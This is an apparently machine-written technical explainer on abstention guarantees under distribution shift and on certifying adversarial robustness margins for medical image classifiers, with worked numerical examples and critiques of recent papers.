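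### What an average leaves open for a rare class

In the earlier example, the classifier made no errors on 300 accepted photographs. If nine of them show diseased eyes, the overall bound is still 1%, but the bound on the share of accepted diseased eyes that the classifier misses is 28%, because the same formula is then applied to only nine correct answers. In Mardhani's experiment, the classifier kept 129 diseased eyes and missed none of them, which gives a bound of 2.3%.

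In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) measured how far a guarantee that holds on average can fail for a rare class, using 15 numerical tabular datasets with rare classes such as card fraud and truck failures. Their method, conformal prediction, gives each case a set of labels that the calibration data have not ruled out. If the set holds one label, the classifier answers, and if it holds both or neither, a human decides. With one cut-off for all cases, a model designed to include the true label 90% of the time can include it for 96% of the common class and under 1% of the rare one.

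The remedy is a separate cut-off for each class, computed only from calibration cases of that class. On average, this raised the share of rare cases whose sets included the true label by 61.7 percentage points. However, a clinic needs at least 19 diseased calibration photographs to limit misses to 5% of diseased eyes, and at least 99 to limit them to 1%. With only nine, a classifier held to the 5% limit can never rule out disease, so it can never answer "healthy" by itself.

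The class-conditional limit is on misses as a share of all diseased eyes, including those sent to a human. If the classifier defers 90% of the diseased eyes, a 5% limit still allows it to miss half of those it answers.

Another approach is to build the limits into training. In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) learn one region of inputs that could be healthy and another that could be diseased, and defer the cases where the regions overlap. They minimize the overlap subject to a separate error limit for each class. The guarantee allows the error for a class to exceed its limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training cases in that class, so it is looser for the rare class.

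A learner that makes no random choices needs some slack in its error limits. Kalan and colleagues construct a problem in which a classifier that must keep its errors strictly below the limits has to defer every case, even with full knowledge of the data, although a rule that meets the limits exactly defers none. A learner that randomizes can meet the limits on average without slack. If the limit is 5% and the learned region may miss 6%, the learner can use that region with probability 5/6 and otherwise treat every input as possibly diseased, which keeps the average miss rate at or below 5%.

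### When the hospital or the camera changes

In the bag of 500 photographs, suppose the calibration cases come from an old camera and the new photograph from a new one. The threshold and the ten possible errors are the same as before, but the new photograph is no longer equally likely to be any of the 500. If the classifier tends to get the new camera's pictures wrong, the chance that this one is among the ten may be far above 2%. The binomial bound also fails, because it assumes that every accepted case has the same chance b of being an error. 300 correct answers on the old camera's pictures provide no bound on a different chance b′ for the new camera's.

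The change can be small. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, points out that magnetic field strength and reconstruction software alter the contrast and texture of MRI scans, while dose and reconstruction method alter the noise in CT. Researchers have seen thresholds miss their targets at new sites, and any other quantity calibrated on past data, such as an estimate of a certified radius, may also be unreliable there.

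Class-conditional limits still hold under a pure prevalence shift, where the share of each class changes but the cases within each class look as they did before. They require calibration and new cases to be exchangeable only within each class. The limit for diseased eyes, for example, still holds when their share falls from 40% to 3%. The overall limit is not guaranteed to hold under such a shift.

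A known limit on the size of the shift would also help. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If this distance is 0.10 between the calibration data and the deployment data, labels included, a guarantee that accepted errors make up at most 2% of all cases weakens to at most 12%. This approach is rarely usable for images, which have many input dimensions. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, note that even in simple cases, the number of samples needed to test whether two distributions are close grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

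### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the clinic knows how the images have changed, it can make the old calibration set imitate the new patients. Let p(x) be the density of image x in the calibration data and q(x) its density in deployment. Each calibration case gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

and the estimate of selective risk becomes the total weight of the accepted errors divided by the total weight of the accepted cases. An image that is three times as common in deployment counts three times.

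This correction assumes covariate shift, under which an image has the same correct label in calibration and deployment. It also requires overlap, so every kind of image seen in deployment must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration set, because weighting cannot make up for images that are absent. The clinic also has to know the weights.

Even when all of this holds, a few calibration cases can have most of the weight. Suppose 294 of the 300 accepted calibration photographs come from the old camera and six from the new one, but the new camera takes 60% of the accepted photographs in deployment.

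| Camera | Calibration cases | Share in deployment | Weight per case | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 294 | 40% | 0.41 | 120 |
| New | 6 | 60% | 30 | 180 |

Six photographs now carry 60% of the weight. One error among them would raise the estimated risk by ten percentage points, while one error on an old-camera photograph would raise it by about 0.14 points. By a common measure, (Σw)²/Σw², the set now provides as much information as about 17 equally weighted photographs, instead of 300.

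Suppose all 300 answers are correct, including the six for photographs from the new camera. If the true error rate were 39% on the new camera and zero on the old one, this result would still occur one time in twenty, and the selective risk in deployment would be about 24%. Reweighting removes the bias from the estimate, but the clinic still has only six photographs from which to estimate the error rate on the new camera.

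The two densities are unknown for whole images, so the usual substitute is to train a second classifier to tell calibration images from deployment images and convert its probabilities into weights. If the new scanner leaves a recognizable noise pattern, the second classifier may separate the two sets perfectly. Nearly every calibration image then gets a weight of about zero, which leaves almost no data for calibration. This can happen even if the noise pattern is irrelevant to the diagnosis, because the weights don't take medical relevance into account.

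### Abstaining where plausible classifiers disagree

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops the overlap assumption and the weights. In its setting, PQ learning, the learner gets labelled images from a training distribution P and unlabelled images from a deployment distribution Q, which can be anything. An adversary may even pick the deployment images. This requires that the learner be allowed to defer and that the true labelling rule belong to a known family of classifiers.

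Suppose, for example, that a disease is present exactly when some measurement lies inside an unknown interval. The training data contain diseased patients at 3 and 6 and healthy ones at 1 and 9, so any interval that starts between 1 and 3 and ends between 6 and 9 fits. Some of these intervals contain 2 and others don't, so the label at 2 is uncertain. None contains 50, so the classifier can answer "healthy" there, even though no training patient had a reading near 50. This relies on the family of candidate rules containing only intervals. If a second disease produced readings near 50, the classifier would label every such patient healthy.

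Their algorithm, Rejectron, works in four steps:

1. Train a classifier h that makes as few errors as possible on the labelled images.
2. Look for another classifier c in the family that agrees with h on the training images but disagrees with it on many of the deployment images that the system still accepts.
3. Defer every input on which c and h disagree.
4. Repeat until no remaining classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the deployment images.

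Every round defers more than a share ε of the deployment images, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

The proof assumes that the true rule f is in the family. Since f fits the training data perfectly, it is one of the candidates in step 2, though nobody has to know which one. If h still made many errors on accepted deployment images, f would disagree with h on every one of those errors, and the search would not have stopped.

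PQ learning makes two promises, which hold together with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The share of deployment cases that the classifier accepts and gets wrong is at most 2ε*, and the share of cases *from the training distribution* that it defers is at most ε*. With n labelled and n unlabelled images,

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Here d is the VC dimension of the family, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have a VC dimension of 2, and neural networks for images have VC dimensions many orders of magnitude larger.

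These numbers are far from practical. For a family of dimension only 10, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 images of each kind, ε* is about 10%, so the promise allows errors on up to 20% of deployment cases. The algorithm may do much better than its bound. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some families, the sum of errors and deferrals cannot fall faster than √(d/n), so a tenfold improvement takes about a hundred times the data. Without a shift, ordinary learning needs only about ten times the data for the same improvement.

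The unlabelled deployment images are essential. If an adversary finds one image that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, it can submit that image repeatedly, and a selector fixed before deployment will accept every copy. Rejectron can detect that many deployment images lie in a region where the training data do not determine the label. In an experiment on handwritten letters, the training set contained only lower-case letters, while the test set also included capitals. A simplified version of a related algorithm, which selects what to defer without using labels, reached high accuracy on the letters it kept and deferred mostly capitals.

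Why does the second promise concern the training distribution? If deployment images are unlike anything in training, deferring nearly all of them may be the right response, so no fixed limit on those deferrals can hold. Goldwasser and colleagues do connect the two rates:

deferral rate on Q ≤ deferral rate on P + total variation distance between P and Q.

In the two-camera example, the new camera supplies 2% of the training images and 60% of the deployment images. If each camera's own pictures have not changed, the total variation distance between training and deployment is 0.58. A deferral rate of 1% on training images then limits deferrals in deployment only to 59%. A second bound covers images that are at most Λ times as common in deployment as in training, and limits deferrals among them to Λ times the training rate. The new camera's images are 30 times as common in deployment, so Λ =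 30 and the limit is 30%. If the new camera was absent from the training data, neither bound prevents the system from deferring every photograph from that camera.

Deferrals of that kind can fall on one group of patients. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning where deferring cases unevenly would itself do harm, and prefer collecting a more diverse training set, even if it costs more.

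The assumption of a perfect rule is hard to relax. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, allow for wrong or changed labels. They take the classifier in the family with the smallest total of training error and deployment error, and write λ_train and λ_test for its two error rates. If η is the permitted deferral rate on training data, their limit on the accepted errors is

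λ_test + (λ_train + lowest training error in the family)/η + ε.

If all three error rates are 1% and the learner may defer 10% of training cases, the limit is 21% plus ε. Allowing it to defer 20% lowers the limit to 11% plus ε. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because in some simple problems either the accepted errors or the deferrals must be at least of the order of √λ_train, which is 10% when λ_train is 1%. A 1% rate of grading errors would not be unusual in a medical dataset.

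### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

Instead of judging each image, a hospital could ask whether the classifier is fit for a new site at all. Testable learning with distribution shift, which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced in 2023, gives the learner that choice. It sees labelled training images and unlabelled deployment images, and it either rejects the deployment or accepts it and returns a classifier. Two conditions have to hold with high probability:

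- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, the classifier's error on the deployment distribution is at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if the deployment inputs follow the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Completeness stops the learner from rejecting everything. But it applies only when the inputs have not shifted, so the learner may reject a site where the shift is harmless. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a more tolerant version, in which the learner must accept whenever the total variation distance is small.

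Such a test can compare *moments*, the averages of products of a few input coordinates. If all moments up to a certain degree nearly match between training and deployment, simple polynomials have nearly the same average error in both. For families of classifiers that polynomials can bracket closely from above and below, this is enough for low training error to imply low deployment error.

For classifiers with a single flat boundary through the origin, Klivans and colleagues have a more direct test that resembles a margin. They use the training data to locate the boundary to within a small error, so labels are certain except in a narrow strip around it. The learner accepts the deployment data if only a small share of the points fall in that strip.

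These efficient tests make no assumption about the deployment inputs, but they require the training inputs to follow a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, and photographs of retinas don't. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that this requirement can't simply be dropped. They prove that, without assumptions about either distribution, an efficient method for accepting or rejecting whole deployments can be turned into an efficient PQ learner. This is surprising because a yes-or-no answer about a whole site seems to contain much less information than a decision about each image.

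In their argument, a learner that rejects must have found some difference between the training and deployment inputs, so it can serve as a weak detector of which set a single input came from. Repeating this on smaller and smaller regions sorts the inputs into three groups. In regions where the learner accepts, its classifier can label the inputs. The system defers inputs in regions that hold mostly deployment inputs. The remaining regions hold so few deployment inputs that any label is acceptable.

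PQ learning without assumptions on the data is already believed to be intractable for quite simple families, including classifiers with one flat boundary, so the result implies that the whole-site version would be intractable for them too. The obstacle is computing time, and more images would not remove it. Being able to request labels for chosen inputs removes it for flat boundaries, but in medicine those inputs might be artificial images that no specialist can grade.

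If the labelling changes, the promise weakens, and no test on images can detect this. Let λ be the smallest total of training and deployment error that any classifier in the family achieves. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that an error of the order of λ is unavoidable. Suppose the training and deployment clinics receive the same kinds of photographs but grade 10% of them differently. Any classifier's error rates at the two clinics must add up to at least 10%, so λ is at least 10%. The deployment still passes the test because the two clinics' photographs look alike.

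### Handing over in the middle of a task

The cases so far have been separate, but a driving system makes a long series of decisions, and each one changes what it will see next. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extend PQ learning to this setting in *Learning When to Stop*. The learner has recordings of what an expert saw and did in a training environment. From the new environment, it has recordings only of what the expert saw, such as dashcam footage from another city that shows the road but not the steering.

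A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. The SeqRejectron method first collects all the policies that fit the training recordings. It then runs one of them and keeps a small group of the others as validators. The system stops at the first situation in which any validator would act differently from the running policy.

A small group of validators is enough. Suppose the validators and a competing policy are all random draws from the same collection. With 19 validators there are 20 policies, and each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the running policy, so the competitor is strictly first at most one time in twenty. This is the same argument as for the 500 photographs, but here the method draws the policies itself, so a change of environment cannot break the exchangeability. The paper extends the argument to guard against every competitor at once, including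 the unknown expert.

There are again two guarantees, that the system rarely stops in the training environment and that in the new one it does little worse than the expert until it stops. If PQ learning were applied separately at every step, the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. Goel and colleagues avoid that growth if the total possible penalty and the complexity of the policies do not increase with the length of the task.

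A system can drive well until the handover and still hand over a car that is already sliding. Goel and colleagues therefore also compare the cost of the whole journey, with the system driving until it stops and the expert driving from then on, to the cost when the expert drives throughout. Their analysis limits this difference too, including for experts who act partly at random. For such experts, the number of labelled recordings needed can grow as 1/ε⁵, where ε is the permitted loss, and must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, so halving the permitted loss takes at least about eight times as many recordings.

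The comparison assumes that the expert takes over instantly and drives as in the recordings. A passenger who has to look up from a phone will not do this, so the guarantee covers the car's state at the handover but not how well the human responds.

### What no method can promise

All these repairs restrict either how the labels can change or which images can appear. Without such a restriction, no useful promise is possible. Suppose two hospitals send the same unlabelled images, but every correct label at one is the opposite of the correct label at the other. A method that has only old labelled data and the new images gets the same information from both, so it accepts the same cases and gives the same answers. Each accepted answer is wrong at exactly one hospital, so at one of them at least half of the accepted answers are wrong.

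A shift that flips only some of the labels has the same effect in proportion. If the hospitals' labels differ on 10% of the accepted images, at least one hospital has a selective risk of 5% or more, whatever the confidence score. The argument also applies to a kind of image that never appeared in training, even when the labelling rule has not changed, unless something is known about the form of that rule. A method can avoid all the classifier's errors by deferring every case to a human, but no method can guarantee both a low error rate and useful coverage for arbitrary new data.

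Labels from the new site avoid the problem. If specialists there grade about 400 photographs, a classifier with a coverage of 0.75 will accept about 300. If it gets all of those right, the bound of about 1% applies again. The clinic then has to assume only that the graders are right and that later patients resemble those in the sample, which is reasonable until the camera, the patients or the grading rules change again.

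## How is a worst-case margin certified?

A certificate covers one image, one fixed classifier and a stated set of changes. Unlike a bound on an error rate, it does not depend on the distribution the image came from.

### The threat model

Researchers call the stated set of changes the *threat model*. It specifies how to measure the size of a change, how large a change may be, and which inputs the claim covers.

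The ℓ2 norm of a change δ to the numbers that make up an image is √(Σδ_i²), the Euclidean distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest |δ_i|. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1, adding 0.01 to every number is a change of 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm and 3.9 in the ℓ2 norm. Raising a single number from 0 to 1 is a change of 1 in both norms.

Many published certificates use ℓ2 limits between 0.14 and 1. In a 224 × 224 colour image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of size 1 spread evenly shifts each value by about 0.66 of a level on the usual 0 to 255 scale, which nobody would notice. Brightening the whole image by ten levels is a change of about 15, far outside these limits.

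The *input margin* of an image x is the distance to the nearest image with a different label:

m(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, call this the robust radius and define the *certified radius* as a lower bound on it. They count the radius as zero if the label is wrong. The usual benchmark figure is *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given value. A clinic can compute the radius for a new patient's photograph, but it needs the correct labels to compute certified accuracy.

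### Why nobody computes the margin exactly

Many image networks use the rectified linear unit, relu(t) = max(t, 0), between their layers. A unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and finding the nearest boundary is a routine calculation. But if 50 units could be either on or off within the allowed changes, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations to consider, about 10¹⁵, and image networks have far more than 50 units.

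Solvers can rule out many combinations without examining them, but no known method avoids the growth in every case. As Qiao and colleagues note, earlier work proved the problem NP-complete, and exact solvers handle only networks of limited size.

An attack can only bound the margin from above. It searches for a changed image that gets a different label, usually by following the gradient of the classifier's loss. If it finds one at a distance of 0.7, the margin is at most 0.7. If it finds none, the margin could still be tiny, because a better search might succeed. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) measured robustness with a 40-step attack in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, and warned that their figures were probably slightly too high for this reason.

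A certificate gives a lower bound on the margin. If it proves that no change smaller than 0.3 alters the label, and an attack succeeds with a change of 0.7, the margin lies between 0.3 and 0.7. A certified radius of zero does not show that an image is fragile, because the proof method may be too crude.

### Lipschitz bounds

A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. For the vector of logits z(x), this means

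‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

Suppose the classifier predicts class y, and j is any other class. The label changes to j only if the gap z_y − z_j falls to zero. For a given movement of the logit vector, the gap shrinks fastest when z_y falls by some amount a, z_j rises by the same amount, and the other logits stay put. The vector has then moved by √(a² + a²) = √2·a, while the gap has shrunk by 2a, or √2 times the movement. A change δ to the image can therefore shrink the gap by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The label is safe as long as this is less than the logit margin, so

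certified radius = (z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎) / (√2·L).

With a logit margin of 1.2 and L = 1, the radius is 1.2/1.414, or about 0.85. The logit margin is the gap to the closest competing class, so the same radius holds for every other class.

Delattre and colleagues point out that computing the Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard. But an upper bound is easy to compute, because the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, and for ReLU it is 1.

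The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. With five such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, but the product is 10¹⁰.

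Delattre and colleagues found a product of about that size in a real network. For ResNet-110, a standard image classifier that they trained with noisy images, the product was 9.7 billion, so a logit margin of 1.2 would give a certified radius below a ten-billionth. They also estimated a constant of 19 by searching near test images for the steepest change they could find. But the search may have missed a steeper direction, so a radius computed from 19 could be too large and cannot serve as a certificate.

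The alternative is to build a network whose product is small and close to the true constant. For LiResNet, an architecture designed for this purpose, the product was 6 and the local estimate was 4.8 after the same noisy training. Many designs use *orthogonal* matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A layer with an orthogonal matrix has a constant of exactly 1, and so does a chain of a hundred such layers.

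Training makes this awkward, because adding an ordinary gradient step to an orthogonal matrix gives a matrix that stretches some directions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, multiply the matrix by a small rotation instead:

X ← X·exp(A), where A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A).

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always a rotation, so X stays orthogonal. Computing the full exponential at every step would be slow. Since the steps are small, they use the first few terms of its series, I + A + A²/2, adding terms when A is larger. The errors build up, so at the end of each pass through the training data they replace X with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

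LipNeXt must also combine information from neighbouring pixels, which ordinary image networks do with convolutions, small grids of weights that slide over the picture. Hu and colleagues prove that, when the picture wraps around at its edges, a convolution on one channel preserves all distances only if its grid has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to do the mixing. Instead of relu, it takes the absolute value of some channels, which cannot increase distances either.

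On ImageNet, a version with two billion parameters reached a certified accuracy of 22.4% at a radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. A separately trained version reached 41.2% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). The best earlier result in the comparison was 40.7%, from a much smaller network trained partly on artificially generated images. Greater stability came with lower ordinary accuracy, which was 57.0% for the network trained for the small radius and 41.0% for the one trained for the large radius.

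Larger networks still help. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making it deeper than 32 layers added less than one percentage point. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, quadrupling the number of parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images to the training set raised both kinds of accuracy.

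### Bound propagation

A Lipschitz constant describes the whole network with one number. Bound propagation instead starts from a particular image and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each unit can take under the allowed changes. If the winning class's lead is positive even at its lowest possible value, the label is certified.

A network with one input and two units shows how this works. Its score is

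s(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x),

and it answers "diseased" when the score is positive. At x = 1 the score is 2 − 1 = 1. The score stays at 1 down to x = 0, then falls, and reaches zero at x = −1. The true margin at x = 1 is therefore 2.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. If x can change by up to ε, it lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For ε up to 2, relu(x + 1) is then at least 2 − ε, and relu(x) is at most 1 + ε. Subtracting gives

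s ≥ (2 − ε) − (1 + ε) = 1 − 2ε,

which is positive only for ε below 0.5. The method certifies a quarter of the true margin. Its lower bound combines the first term at x = 1 − ε with the second term at x = 1 + ε, but x can't have both values at once. Intervals record the range of each term and lose the fact that both depend on the same x.

*Linear relaxation* keeps that dependence by bounding each unit with a linear function of x. For ε up to 1, x never falls below zero, so both units stay on. The first term equals x + 1 and the second equals x, so x cancels and the score is exactly 1. The certified radius is therefore at least 1.

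When ε is between 1 and 2, relu(x) has a kink inside the range. A straight line between the two ends of its graph lies above it everywhere in between. For ε = 1.5, x runs from −0.5 to 2.5, and relu(x) runs from 0 to 2.5, so

relu(x) ≤ (2.5/3)·(x + 0.5).

The first unit is still on across the whole range and equals x + 1. Subtracting gives s ≥ 0.17x + 0.58, whose lowest value on the range is 0.5, at x = −0.5. The interval method gives a lower bound of −2 for the same range. In general, the linear bound is 2 − ε, which is positive for every ε below 2 and recovers the whole margin.

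In larger networks, linear relaxation usually certifies a smaller margin than the true one. At ε = 1.5, the straight line lies 0.42 above relu(x) at the kink. This gap doesn't affect the bound in this example because the lowest score occurs at the end of the range, where the line touches the graph. But a deep network can have thousands of kinks, and the gaps from one layer widen the ranges in the next. Splitting a unit into its "on" and "off" cases closes its gap but doubles the number of cases, so splitting every unit produces the same 2⁵⁰ combinations as the exact method.

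Qiao and colleagues describe such methods as more scalable than exact solvers, though the methods restrict the network's architecture and fail to certify some images. Computing the intervals and lines requires the network's weights, so a hospital could not use them on a commercial classifier whose weights it cannot see.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives up on analysing the original network f and replaces it with a new classifier g. To label an image, g adds random noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and takes the most frequent answer:

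g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c),

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no change with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the label given by g. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler and more cautious version is R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

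To see why this holds, suppose an adversary moves the image x by a vector δ of length r. The base network f can be any network that gives class A to 90% of the noisy copies around x. The worst such network is the one whose share of class A copies falls the most when the centre of the noise moves from x to x + δ. This move makes each noisy copy more or less common, by a factor that depends only on how far the copy lies along the direction of δ. Copies far in the opposite direction become much rarer. The worst network therefore gives class A to all the copies behind some flat boundary at a right angle to δ, and another class to all the copies in front of it.

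The noise along δ is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. For 90% of it to lie behind the boundary, the boundary has to be 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 in front of x. A move of r reduces that distance to 0.64 − r. Class A still gets 75% of the copies after a move of 0.3, and its share drops to half after a move of 0.64. Any other network that gives class A 90% of the copies at x will give it at least as large a share after the same move. The formula is therefore the best possible if p_A is all we know about the network.

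With many classes, using the runner-up's probability can make the certified radius much larger. If the top class gets 45% of the noisy copies and no other class gets more than 10%, the simple version certifies nothing, since 45% is below a half. The full formula gives a radius of 0.29.

The theorem applies to the smoothed classifier g, so a clinic that certifies an image with smoothing but uses the original network f for the diagnosis has no certificate for that diagnosis.

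#### Estimating the probability

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from samples. The usual procedure draws a small set of noisy copies, often 100, to choose the class. It then draws a fresh set, often 100,000, and computes a lower bound on p_A with the binomial formula that also bounds selective risk. If the network assigns the chosen class to 90,000 of the 100,000 copies, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.897, and the radius is 0.63 instead of the 0.64 it would be if p_A were exactly 0.9.

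With 99.9% confidence, unlucky sampling may give up to one image in a thousand a radius that is too large. A hospital that certifies 100,000 images a year should allow for up to 100 such false certificates. The stated radius is not guaranteed for these images, though their labels may still be correct.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/n), which is always below 1. The table shows the largest radius the simple formula can give with noise of 0.5.

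| Noisy copies | Largest possible certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the certified margin than the one before. Doubling the noise doubles every figure in the table, but it also makes the images harder to recognize. Noise of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 127 grey levels.

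Smoothing fails almost completely on a network that was not trained on noisy images. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), a smoothed CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images had a certified accuracy of 8.4% at a radius of 0, no better than guessing among ten classes. Training on noisy images raised certified accuracy to 63.4% at a radius of 0, and it was 21.8% at a radius of 1. Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies took 9.8 seconds for CIFAR-10 and about two minutes for ImageNet.

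Using the runner-up's probability requires bounds that hold for several classes at once. The standard correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of classes, which is 1,000 on ImageNet. Delattre and colleagues use the first set of noisy copies to merge the unlikely classes into one group. This typically leaves three to five groups, so each bound can use between a fifth and a third of the permitted chance of error instead of a thousandth.

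### Replacing the noisy copies with a formula

Lin and colleagues tried to avoid both the slow sampling and the training on noise. Their method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, runs the network once on the clean image and approximates what noise would do to the output:

1. It treats the layers before the last as a linear function near the image, so Gaussian noise in the pixels becomes Gaussian noise in the logits. It also adds some uncertainty about the weights of the last layer.
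2. It replaces the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of numbers that add up to one.
3. It draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which is cheap because each sample has only as many numbers as there are classes. It counts how often the predicted class has the highest probability.
4. It computes a lower bound from that count and puts it into the radius formula as if it were p_A.

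Certification took 0.7 seconds per image for CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds for ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobby computer, the time for one compact network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds. Lin and colleagues report a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 85.4% at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1, without training on noise.

These figures should not count as certified accuracy in the usual sense, because the bound in the last step concerns the Dirichlet distribution. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's theorem requires a bound on how often the network itself chooses the class on noisy images. In the paper's own comparison, using CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, direct sampling certified 8.4% of images at a radius of 0, while the formula certified 85.4%. So on at least 77% of the test images, the formula put the correct class above one half when direct sampling could not.

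The linear approximation is a likely cause. It is accurate for small changes, but noise of 0.5 in each of the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image typically has an ℓ2 size of about 28. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one it replaces when the logits vary little. But their proof does not cover the linear approximation, and the radius does not allow for the error from either approximation. The method could be useful as a quick estimate, but a user who needs a guarantee still has to run the network on noisy copies of the image.

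### Randomness inside the network

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents HyCAS, a network that combines Lipschitz limits with noise. HyCAS is one of the few certified methods with results on medical images. Each block passes its input through three parallel streams. One removes fine detail, another applies a convolution with a limited stretching factor, and the third applies a random projection. Every stream then multiplies its features by random numbers between 0 and 1 and adds the result to the original features, so each stream can stretch distances by a factor of at most 2.

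Ten blocks that each double distances could stretch them by a factor of 1,024. To keep the whole network's constant at 2, Dhar and colleagues shrink the last layer after training, which shrinks the logit margins too. They average the logits over the internal randomness and use

certified radius = logit margin / 4.

This radius is smaller than it needs to be. The proof lets the top logit fall and the runner-up rise by the full 2‖δ‖ each, but the logit vector as a whole can't move far enough for both to happen. The formula with √2 divides the margin by 2.83, so a margin of 1.2 would certify a radius of 0.42 instead of 0.30.

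The step that mixes the three streams has a more serious problem. It weights the streams differently in each channel, but the proof checks each channel separately, which does not bound the change in the whole output. Suppose one stream copies a single number x into channel 1 and another copies it into channel 2. Neither stream increases distances. If the mix takes channel 1 almost entirely from the first stream and channel 2 almost entirely from the second, its output is close to (x, x), which moves √2 times as far as x does. With three streams, the factor can approach √3 in every block. The published proof therefore does not establish the limit of 2, and the radii may be too large.

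With that reservation, these are the reported certified accuracies on chest X-rays and on close-up photographs of skin lesions.

| Images | Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.25 | 81.6% | 61.9% | 38.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 1.0 | 71.7% | 60.6% | 41.4% |
| Skin lesions | 0.25 | 97.2% | 60.5% | 35.4% |
| Skin lesions | 1.0 | 88.2% | 61.9% | 38.5% |

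Dhar and colleagues report that ordinary smoothing with noise of 0.25 certified 15.7% of chest X-rays at a radius of 1. This figure should be zero, because the largest possible radius with their stated settings (100,000 noisy copies of each image and 99.9% confidence) is 0.95. The advantage of HyCAS over ordinary smoothing on medical images still needs an independent check.

Their certification algorithm can also return a radius that is too large. It computes one radius by smoothing the input and another from the logit margin, then returns the label with the larger radius. The two radii belong to different classifiers, which can disagree. Suppose that on one image the first gives "diseased" with a radius of 0.3 and the second gives "healthy" with a radius of 0.9, so the system returns "healthy" with a radius of 0.9. After a change of size 0.5, the second still gives "healthy", but its radius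 may have fallen to 0.4, while the first may give "diseased" with a radius of 0.6. The system then returns "diseased", although the change was well within the original radius of 0.9. Using one of the two classifiers throughout would avoid this.

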